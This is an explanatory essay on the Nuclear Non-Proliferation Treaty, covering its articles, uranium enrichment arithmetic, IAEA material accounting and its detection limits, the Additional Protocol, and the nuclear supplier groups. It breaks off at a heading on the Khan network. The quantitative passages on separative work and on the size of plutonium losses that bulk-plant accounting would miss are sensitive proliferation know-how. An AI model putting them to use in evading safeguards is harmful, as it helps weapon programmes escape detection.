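# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cap on destructive technology, and whether the model extends to several technologies at once

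## What the treaty forbids, permits and promises

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It aims to prevent proliferation, which is the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to states or groups that lack it. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because each tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They keep their weapons but may not transfer them to others. Every other member forgoes nuclear weapons and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, these states get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

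Almost every country has joined the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts membership at 191 states, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026, nine do. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, starts from this gap. The gap is puzzling because dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb.

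### The material a bomb cannot do without

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, the split releases more neutrons, and those split further nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. Weapon builders rely on highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, together called fissile material, to sustain the reaction. States have to make both, because neither can be mined. An appendix to *World nuclear forces* by Kristensen and Korda (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how they do it.

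About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want more than 90 per cent. The IAEA treats 20 per cent as the point at which uranium becomes directly usable in a weapon, though some studies put the practical threshold nearer 10.

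The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons, and most of the enrichment needed for weapons is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach the 5 per cent uranium-235 used in reactor fuel, and only about 130 more to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons.

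Engineers calculate this exactly by giving each kilogram of uranium with a uranium-235 share of x a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant, including waste, minus the value of what went in. With waste at 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units of separative work. The plant has done roughly 78 per cent of that work by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent, so starting from a stock of ordinary reactor fuel avoids most of it.

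In any uranium-fuelled reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Power companies reprocess spent fuel to recycle it. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. Plutonium from power reactors typically contains 50 to 60 per cent, but according to the SIPRI appendix, even this reactor-grade material is usable in a first-generation weapon.

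Nuclear technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Any state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon material. A state that could build a weapon quickly but has not built one has what specialists call latency. Japan is the standard example. It owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, which breaks no rule. Of this, 8.6 tonnes are in Japan under IAEA inspection and the rest is in France and Britain. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear-weapons grantmaking at the charity Longview Philanthropy, estimates in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

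Fissile material is also the chokepoint in making nuclear weapons, because every weapon needs it and only a few suppliers control it. Knowledge of bomb design spread early, but the large industrial plants that produce fissile material are harder to copy and hide. Russia, China, France and the British-Dutch-German company Urenco hold more than 99 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, calculated from SIPRI's list of enrichment plants.

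That figure makes the chokepoint look more effective than it is, because a weapons programme needs very little capacity by commercial standards. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, has a plant at Kahuta with less than a hundredth of the capacity of Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands.

### From the Baruch Plan to a permanent treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear technology was far more ambitious than the NPT. In March 1946 a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson and the public-power administrator David Lilienthal concluded that inspecting national nuclear industries would not work, because peaceful and military programs share most of the same steps. The committee proposed an international authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants.

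President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea at the United Nations that June, and Baruch added a demand that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. It would probably have failed however it was worded. Andrei Gromyko, who had argued the Soviet case, wrote four decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his (cited in Robichaud).

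The United States then tried to keep its nuclear technology secret, but this failed when the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with the world. The IAEA followed in 1957, with the task of both promoting and overseeing nuclear energy. Over the next two decades, American and Soviet programmes supplied research reactors to almost 60 states, many of them fuelled with highly enriched uranium. Robichaud argues that this trade sped up the spread of the physical ability to make a bomb.

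The treaty grew out of an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1961. The resolution asked states with nuclear weapons not to hand them over and other states not to acquire them, but it did not restrict existing arsenals or national nuclear industries. The CSIS analysis credits the surprise of China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, with pushing Washington and Moscow to work together. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members made it permanent on 11 May 1995.

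The outcome was close to the arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal had rejected: national ownership of dangerous plants, with inspectors visiting.

### The articles and the exchange they form

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has eleven short articles, six of which contain the main provisions.

**Article I** bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The United States stations nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, whose own aircraft could deliver them in a war, and the text does not settle whether this arrangement breaks the ban. NATO governments hold that no transfer occurs while Americans keep custody of the bombs. Critics answer that an air force that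 trains to drop nuclear bombs can hardly be called non-nuclear.

**Article II** places matching limits on non-nuclear-weapon states, which may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in manufacturing them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot acquire a bomb by calling it a tool for digging canals, a use that engineers took seriously in the 1960s. But the article does not define "manufacture". A state that enriches uranium and trains physicists has not manufactured a weapon, and Robichaud notes that it can come very close to having one while still complying.

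**Article III** requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards (the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that verify peaceful use) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent obligation. The article's second paragraph bars every party from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material.

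Article IV offers access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for the treaty's limits on weapons. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II, and commits those able to help to do so. It does not name enrichment or reprocessing, but states that want their own plants read the right as covering both. The United States has tried since 2004 to stop further states from acquiring either technology, and the legal dispute over how far the right extends remains unresolved.

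**Article VI**, a single sentence, sets out the disarmament side of the treaty's bargain. Every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. Read literally, the article requires only negotiation. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read it more strictly and held unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, though it set no deadline.

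**Article X** lets a party withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must name the events, but it alone decides whether they justify withdrawal. Only North Korea has used the clause. In November 2026, Iranian legislators were debating whether to use it, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

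Together, these provisions make a trade in which non-nuclear states forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. The terms are lopsided, because a state that gives up the bomb does so at once and under inspection, while the disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectorate. Non-nuclear states have also had no expiry date to bargain with since 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told reporters after the 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without agreement, that nuclear-weapon states are wrong to expect others to keep their side of the trade whether or not they keep their own.

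It is less clear that the trade keeps states in the treaty. Robichaud points out that by joining, a state can credibly show its neighbours that it is not seeking the bomb, and learn the same about them, a benefit that no clause lists as part of the trade. If that is the main attraction, slow disarmament reduces goodwill toward the treaty but does not drive members out. The record so far fits this reading a little better, since the one state to leave blamed American hostility rather than slow disarmament, though a single departure is weak evidence.

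### What is capped

The treaty limits how many states hold nuclear weapons. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 show how warheads are distributed among the nine states that have them, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Estimated warheads | Standing under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
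| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | No acknowledged test | 90 | Never joined |

The 1967 cut-off in practice fixes the number of recognized nuclear-weapon states at five, although nine countries have ended up with nuclear weapons. India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean disarming first. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's 35-member governing board.

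The treaty sets no limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which hold about 96 per cent of the world's warheads. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had some 57,000 warheads between them. The deep cuts since then came from separate decisions and from bilateral agreements, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Kristensen and Korda find that the world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The number of warheads in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

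The treaty also does not cap enrichment itself. Six of the fourteen states on SIPRI's list of enrichment plants have no nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Some of those plants are idle or of uncertain status, but the Dutch one is running and has around ninety times the capacity that Iran's main plant at Natanz had in early 2025, so size does not explain why Natanz became an international crisis. The treaty's only restriction on knowledge is its ban on helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to build a bomb. Article IV asks members to exchange scientific information as fully as possible, and no clause governs what a country's own physicists may learn.

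The treaty limits only how many states own one kind of weapon, but it has become a model for proposals to control other technologies. The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have argued that efforts to build superintelligence will eventually need something like an IAEA. Whether the nuclear model can be extended this way depends on the answers to three questions. How did the cap work, and how much of the restraint came from the treaty rather than from alliances, sanctions or lack of interest in the bomb? Why have comparable caps failed for other technologies? And can caps hold in several fields at once, when AI, biotechnology, cyber tools and manufacturing are all advancing and spreading destructive capability?

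## How inspectors account for nuclear material

Article III of the NPT obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards but leaves the method to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. The agency drew up the standard agreement in the early 1970s. Under it, inspectors aim to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. According to *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, the IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, and the council and governments are responsible for enforcement.

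### How much, and how soon

To plan their visits, inspectors need to know how much material is significant and how quickly they must detect its diversion. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive device. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium that Japan keeps at home equal 1,075 significant quantities.

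The time limits are based on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process and has made all the other parts of the device. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. The timeliness goals in the table come from IAEA (2001), an edition of the glossary published two decades before the current one.

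| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
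| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the estimated time a state would need to convert the material into metal weapon parts. Even if inspections ran perfectly on schedule, governments might therefore get no warning before the parts were finished. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the state has everything else ready, which few would, but the gap is still a good reason to worry more about stocks of separated material than about reactors.

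### From a declaration to a balance

Accounting begins before any nuclear material arrives. A government informs the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility and then supplies the design on a standard questionnaire. Inspectors check the finished building against that design. They divide the plant into material balance areas, zones they can audit separately, and choose the points where the operator will measure the material passing through.

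Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so the standard agreement largely leaves out mines and ore. Accounting ends when a reactor has consumed the material, or when the operator has diluted it or lost it in waste to the point that recovering it is impractical.

The plant's operator weighs, samples and analyses all material that enters or leaves each area, and records the results in a ledger. A national authority compiles the ledgers into reports for the IAEA. About once a year the operator also takes a physical inventory, measuring all the material on hand.

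Inspectors compare the ledgers with the government's reports, then check both against the material. They count items, measure a random selection with radiation detectors and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. How many items they measure depends on how sure they need to be. For fresh reactor fuel, they might count every item and measure enough to have a 50 per cent chance of catching a gross defect.

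Counting works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large metal assemblies with serial numbers. Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel handle material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid. Inspectors there have nothing to count and depend on measurement. Their main tool is a sum called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

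Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 385 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities. Someone may have taken the plutonium, but it may also be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly off. MUF is almost never zero at a bulk plant, and it is negative when the operator finds more material than the records show.

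Governments accept this scrutiny partly because the IAEA keeps what it learns confidential. The basic safeguards documents, collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbid the agency to publish what it finds in a state, except for summary lists and information that all the states concerned agree to release. Outsiders see the agency's conclusions but seldom see the measurements behind them.

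### The limit of measurement

Whether 15 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. The plant in this example handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA expected plutonium accounting at reprocessing plants to have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, which would give this plant's annual balance a standard error of 80 kg. Measurement error alone would then push MUF more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year in three.

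Inspectors have to choose a level of MUF that triggers an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is missing, they must set that level 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trip the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

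Smallest loss reliably detected = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. Losing one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Lowering the alarm level does not help, because an alarm set at 8 kg would go off in 46 per cent of the years when nothing was missing, and each time the IAEA would have to ask a government where its plutonium had gone. Better instruments help, but to detect a loss of 8 kg through annual accounting alone, this plant would have to cut its uncertainty from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The difficulty comes from the plant's size, since an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be good enough at a facility handling about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

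### Seals, cameras and monthly balances

The IAEA therefore backs up the accounts with containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, tanks and containers that material can leave only by known routes, with seals on the openings. Surveillance mostly means cameras. A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not stop anyone from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera footage shows no movement, inspectors can rely on the last measurement without repeating it.

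The IAEA inspects nuclear material routinely and on a large scale. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

More frequent accounting recovers some of the lost sensitivity. If the plant closes its balance every month, it handles only about 667 kg between closings, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect within a month falls to 22 kg. But twelve balances a year create twelve chances of a false alarm. To keep the yearly rate at 5 per cent, inspectors must set a higher alarm level each month, which raises the detectable loss to about 28.5 kg, or 3.6 significant quantities. Detection at a real plant would be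 somewhat worse, because the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is inside tanks and pipes while the plant keeps running, and the error in that estimate does not shrink when the period is shorter.

Monthly balances help most against what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in a single action. They help less against protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over the year, because inspectors have to combine the monthly balances to detect it. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the error for the year is 6.7 kg × √12, or about 23 kg, and the detectable loss is about 76 kg. If the errors share a cause, such as a badly calibrated scale, they do not cancel, and the detectable loss for the year returns to 264 kg.

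Containment and surveillance matter most for slow losses, because a camera at an exit works equally well all year. But cameras don't measure the amount of material, and there is no agreed way to combine the chance that a camera records a removal with the statistics of the material balance. The IAEA's confidence that nothing is missing from the largest bulk plants therefore rests partly on judgement. This is a real but narrow weakness, because few non-nuclear-weapon states run plants of this size.

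### Iraq's undeclared programme

All of this accounting starts from a list of sites and materials that the government supplies. Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked whether the list was correct and had few ways to find out whether it was complete.

Iraq joined the NPT in the treaty's early years. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the accounts for its declared material balanced. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they found a large secret weapons programme, some of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that safeguards had largely missed the programme and that it exposed gaps involving undeclared sites and foreign purchases.

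North Korea exposed the same weakness a year later. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single run, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several runs. The analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

Checking declared sites is useful despite what happened in Iraq, because inspections of a country's civilian plants force a government that wants a bomb to build a second set in secret. This costs more, takes longer and gives foreign intelligence services something to find. But the inspections protect other countries only if somebody also looks for the secret plants. In a paper on the working culture of safeguards, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as the end of one stage in the system's history.

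### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which sorted possible improvements into those it could make under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority from states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Each state decides whether to conclude a protocol based on this model, and declining does not breach the NPT.

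A state with a protocol in force must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and on as little as two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already visiting. States must issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a government cannot delay a visit by holding up a visa (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021).

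The protocol also widened the use of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyse the particles that stick to it. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic traces, and the mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether somebody has enriched the uranium and how far. Sampling can therefore reveal work that a plant's operator never recorded, which accounting cannot do. The protocol allows sampling across a wide area, away from any known site, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the procedure and the agency has consulted the state.

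The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of June 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since joined them, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), so the total is now at least 146. Six of these, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, have not placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2024, by the IAEA's figures, 45 states had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material but had no protocol in force. That number understates their importance, because Argentina, which has an enrichment plant, is missing from the list of states in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

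When a state has both agreements, the IAEA can seek to draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It must find no sign of diversion, of unrecorded production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According to the EU statement, 75 states have met this standard and 63 more are still under evaluation. Ukraine is not among the 75, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. All three tests rely on an absence of evidence, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on how well inspectors have searched.

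The agency has also changed how it decides where to look. Under criteria that it developed between 1988 and 1995, the type of facility and the amount of material in it determined how often inspectors came, whichever country they were in. States with large civilian industries took up most of the effort, however open they were. Under the state-level approach, analysts instead map the technically plausible routes by which a particular country could obtain one significant quantity, and they plan inspections to cover those routes. They weigh six factors:

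- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the country's fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- the inspection methods that the IAEA can use there
- the government's cooperation
- the agency's past experience in the country

The analysis does not judge whether the government wants a bomb. This matters politically because Russia and several other states objected in the early 2010s that tailored inspections would let the agency favour some states over others. The IAEA replied that the approach gave it no new rights. The case for tailoring seems stronger than the objection, since equal treatment had meant that inspectors spent their time on buildings instead of on the most likely routes to a weapon. However, tailoring requires governments to trust analysis that they mostly cannot read.

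A gap remains even where a state has signed every safeguards agreement. The standard agreement lets a government take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than explosives, which in practice means fuel for submarine reactors. The government must first agree an arrangement with the IAEA, and the material returns to safeguards afterwards, but inspectors cannot apply the usual checks in between. In June 2026 the agency was still discussing such arrangements with states that plan nuclear-powered vessels.

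The other gap is a lack of access. By September 2026, inspectors had carried out only one inspection in Iran in more than six months and could no longer confirm the location of uranium they had once measured, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

### A threshold that physics fixes

Production of fissile material is easier to observe than the later stages of a weapons programme, which, as Allison and Herzog explain, a state can carry out in small laboratories. Material also suits a lasting rule, because the amount of plutonium or uranium-235 a bomb needs depends chiefly on how the nuclei behave when neutrons strike them, which engineers cannot change. The significant quantities in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition, although the speed of the world's fastest computer rose more than 100,000-fold in the meantime. A negotiator can write 8 kg into an inspection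 plan and expect the figure to remain valid in thirty years, whereas a limit on the computing power used to train AI models would become outdated as developers learned to get the same results with less.

The exact figure is still a human choice. Thomas Cochran, a physicist who worked for many years at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has long argued that the significant quantities are too high because a skilled designer needs less material. If the IAEA accepted his argument, inspectors would have to look for smaller losses, and the large bulk plants would fall even further short of the goal. But the IAEA would have to make this correction only once, and the new figure would be as stable as the old one, because physics sets a minimum amount of material that even the best design needs.

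Finding that amount of material can, however, become harder or easier. As a nuclear industry grows, its plants handle more material, so the same percentage error hides more significant quantities. A small centrifuge plant is also easier to hide than the gaseous diffusion plants that the first nuclear powers used to enrich uranium, because it needs far less space and electricity. Inspectors' tools have improved too, but Allison and Herzog observe that they have improved in jumps, after failures. The Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq, and closer tracking of trade and shipping followed the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology abroad.

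## How suppliers restrict equipment and know-how

A government that wants uninspected fissile material needs enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and if it cannot make that equipment, it has to buy it abroad. Article III of the NPT allows such sales to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. The rule applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for the purpose, a phrase the treaty does not define. A country that read the phrase strictly would lose orders to one that read it loosely, so suppliers had a commercial reason as well as a security one to agree on what it meant.

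### The two supplier groups

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna in a group chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reproduces its history. The committee drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The list covers uranium, thorium and plutonium, reactors, and the equipment for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and making heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons.

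Before selling a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, a committee member must get the buyer to accept three conditions. The buyer may not divert the material to explosives, must accept safeguards on the goods and on any nuclear material they produce, and may not resell the goods to another such state without the same safeguards. Members revise the list as technology changes. They added detail on gas centrifuges in 1984 and expanded the list most in 1994, when they added equipment for laser, chemical and other methods of enrichment.

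India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London with France, a major exporter that had refused to join the NPT. These meetings were the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose account of its history appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group published its guidelines in 1978 and then did almost nothing until 1991.

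Iraq's weapons programme prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to become active again. Export controls at the time covered finished nuclear equipment, but Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make the listed items itself. In 1992 the group therefore adopted another list, of dual-use goods, which covers the later stages of making a weapon as well as the production of fissile material. Members also agreed to notify each other when they refused a dual-use export, and to consult the government that had refused before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one supplier to get the goods from another.

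In 1992 the suppliers also decided to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Under the Zangger conditions, a state outside the NPT can import a reactor, accept inspectors there, and run an uninspected plant elsewhere with staff trained at the imported reactor. The 1992 rule ruled this out for new sales.

| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
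|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 states, all NPT parties | 48 governments |
| First published list | 1974 | 1978 |
| Goods covered | Made for nuclear use | Made for nuclear use and, since 1992, dual-use |
| Safeguards required of non-nuclear-weapon states | On the goods supplied and material made with them | On all nuclear activities, since 1992 |
| Legal force | None, except through national law | None, except through national law |

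The suppliers group has no secretariat or budget. It decides by consensus, so any participant can block a rule change or a new member. The group does not vote on individual sales. Each government issues its own export licences and judges for itself whether a sale fits the guidelines. China joined in 2004 and later built more power reactors for Pakistan despite other governments' objections, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered the reactors.

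### India's exception and the right to technology

In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the group waived the full-scope condition for India, which has never joined the NPT. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol, follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows suppliers to sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities.

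Supporters of the waiver argued that India was never going to disarm to join the treaty, so the realistic choice was between inspecting some of its plants and inspecting very few. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Both points are sound, but the waiver also had a drawback outside India. Other states had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities to gain access to the nuclear market, while India gained access and kept its weapons. Since 2016, China has used the consensus rule to hold up India's application to join the group.

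The waiver intensified an older dispute over Article IV, which promises NPT members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most members do not belong to the group that sets the terms of that access. The suppliers acknowledge complaints that they deprive others of technology and impose rules on states that had no part in writing them. They reply, in the account that the IAEA circulated, that few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

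That reply is fair but incomplete. A count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused, and it is weak evidence about enrichment and reprocessing, on which suppliers are strictest. In June 2011 the group limited transfers of these technologies to states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations and meet agreed standards for safeguards, safety and security, which the White House (2011) welcomed. The suppliers have a strong legal case, since no clause of the treaty obliges a particular country to sell an enrichment plant, but their political case is weaker because the states that need their goods gave up the bomb partly in exchange for them.

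### Does civilian help spread weapons?

Suppliers restrict enrichment far more tightly than ordinary reactors or training because they assume most civilian help is harmless. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, challenged this assumption using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that cooperation builds expertise and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme look more feasible to a government under threat.

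Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied a narrower category he calls sensitive assistance: help with weapon design, supplies of weapon-usable material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants, such as France gave Israel. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he found that states receiving such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He and three other scholars also responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If Kroenig is right, suppliers can guard a few technologies and sell the rest, but Fuhrmann holds that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

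In both studies, the wish for a weapon may explain the assistance, because states seeking a bomb go looking for help. Fuhrmann also found, in another study, that suppliers give civilian aid partly to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies, and such countries are likely to have dangerous neighbours whether or not anyone helps them. Statistical controls for rivalry reduce this problem but do not remove it. Weapons projects are also rare. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 dedicated ones since the nuclear age began. Agreements outnumber them by more than 100 to one, so an agreement on its own is a poor predictor of a bomb.

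Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested a different form of the claim by comparing countries that had or were building power reactors with other countries. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. There have been so few weapons projects that such a test could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, if power reactors were the quickest way to a bomb, as many analysts had feared, the effect should have been large enough to detect.

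Miller accepts that reactors add to a state's technical ability but argues that two political effects offset this. Foreign purchases, visible plants and inspectors give intelligence agencies more chances to notice a parallel weapons programme, and a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Both effects exist largely because governments feared that civilian energy would spread weapons and built controls to prevent it. His result is therefore a poor argument for relaxing those controls, and Fuhrmann could still be right about what aid would do without them.

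### The Khan network

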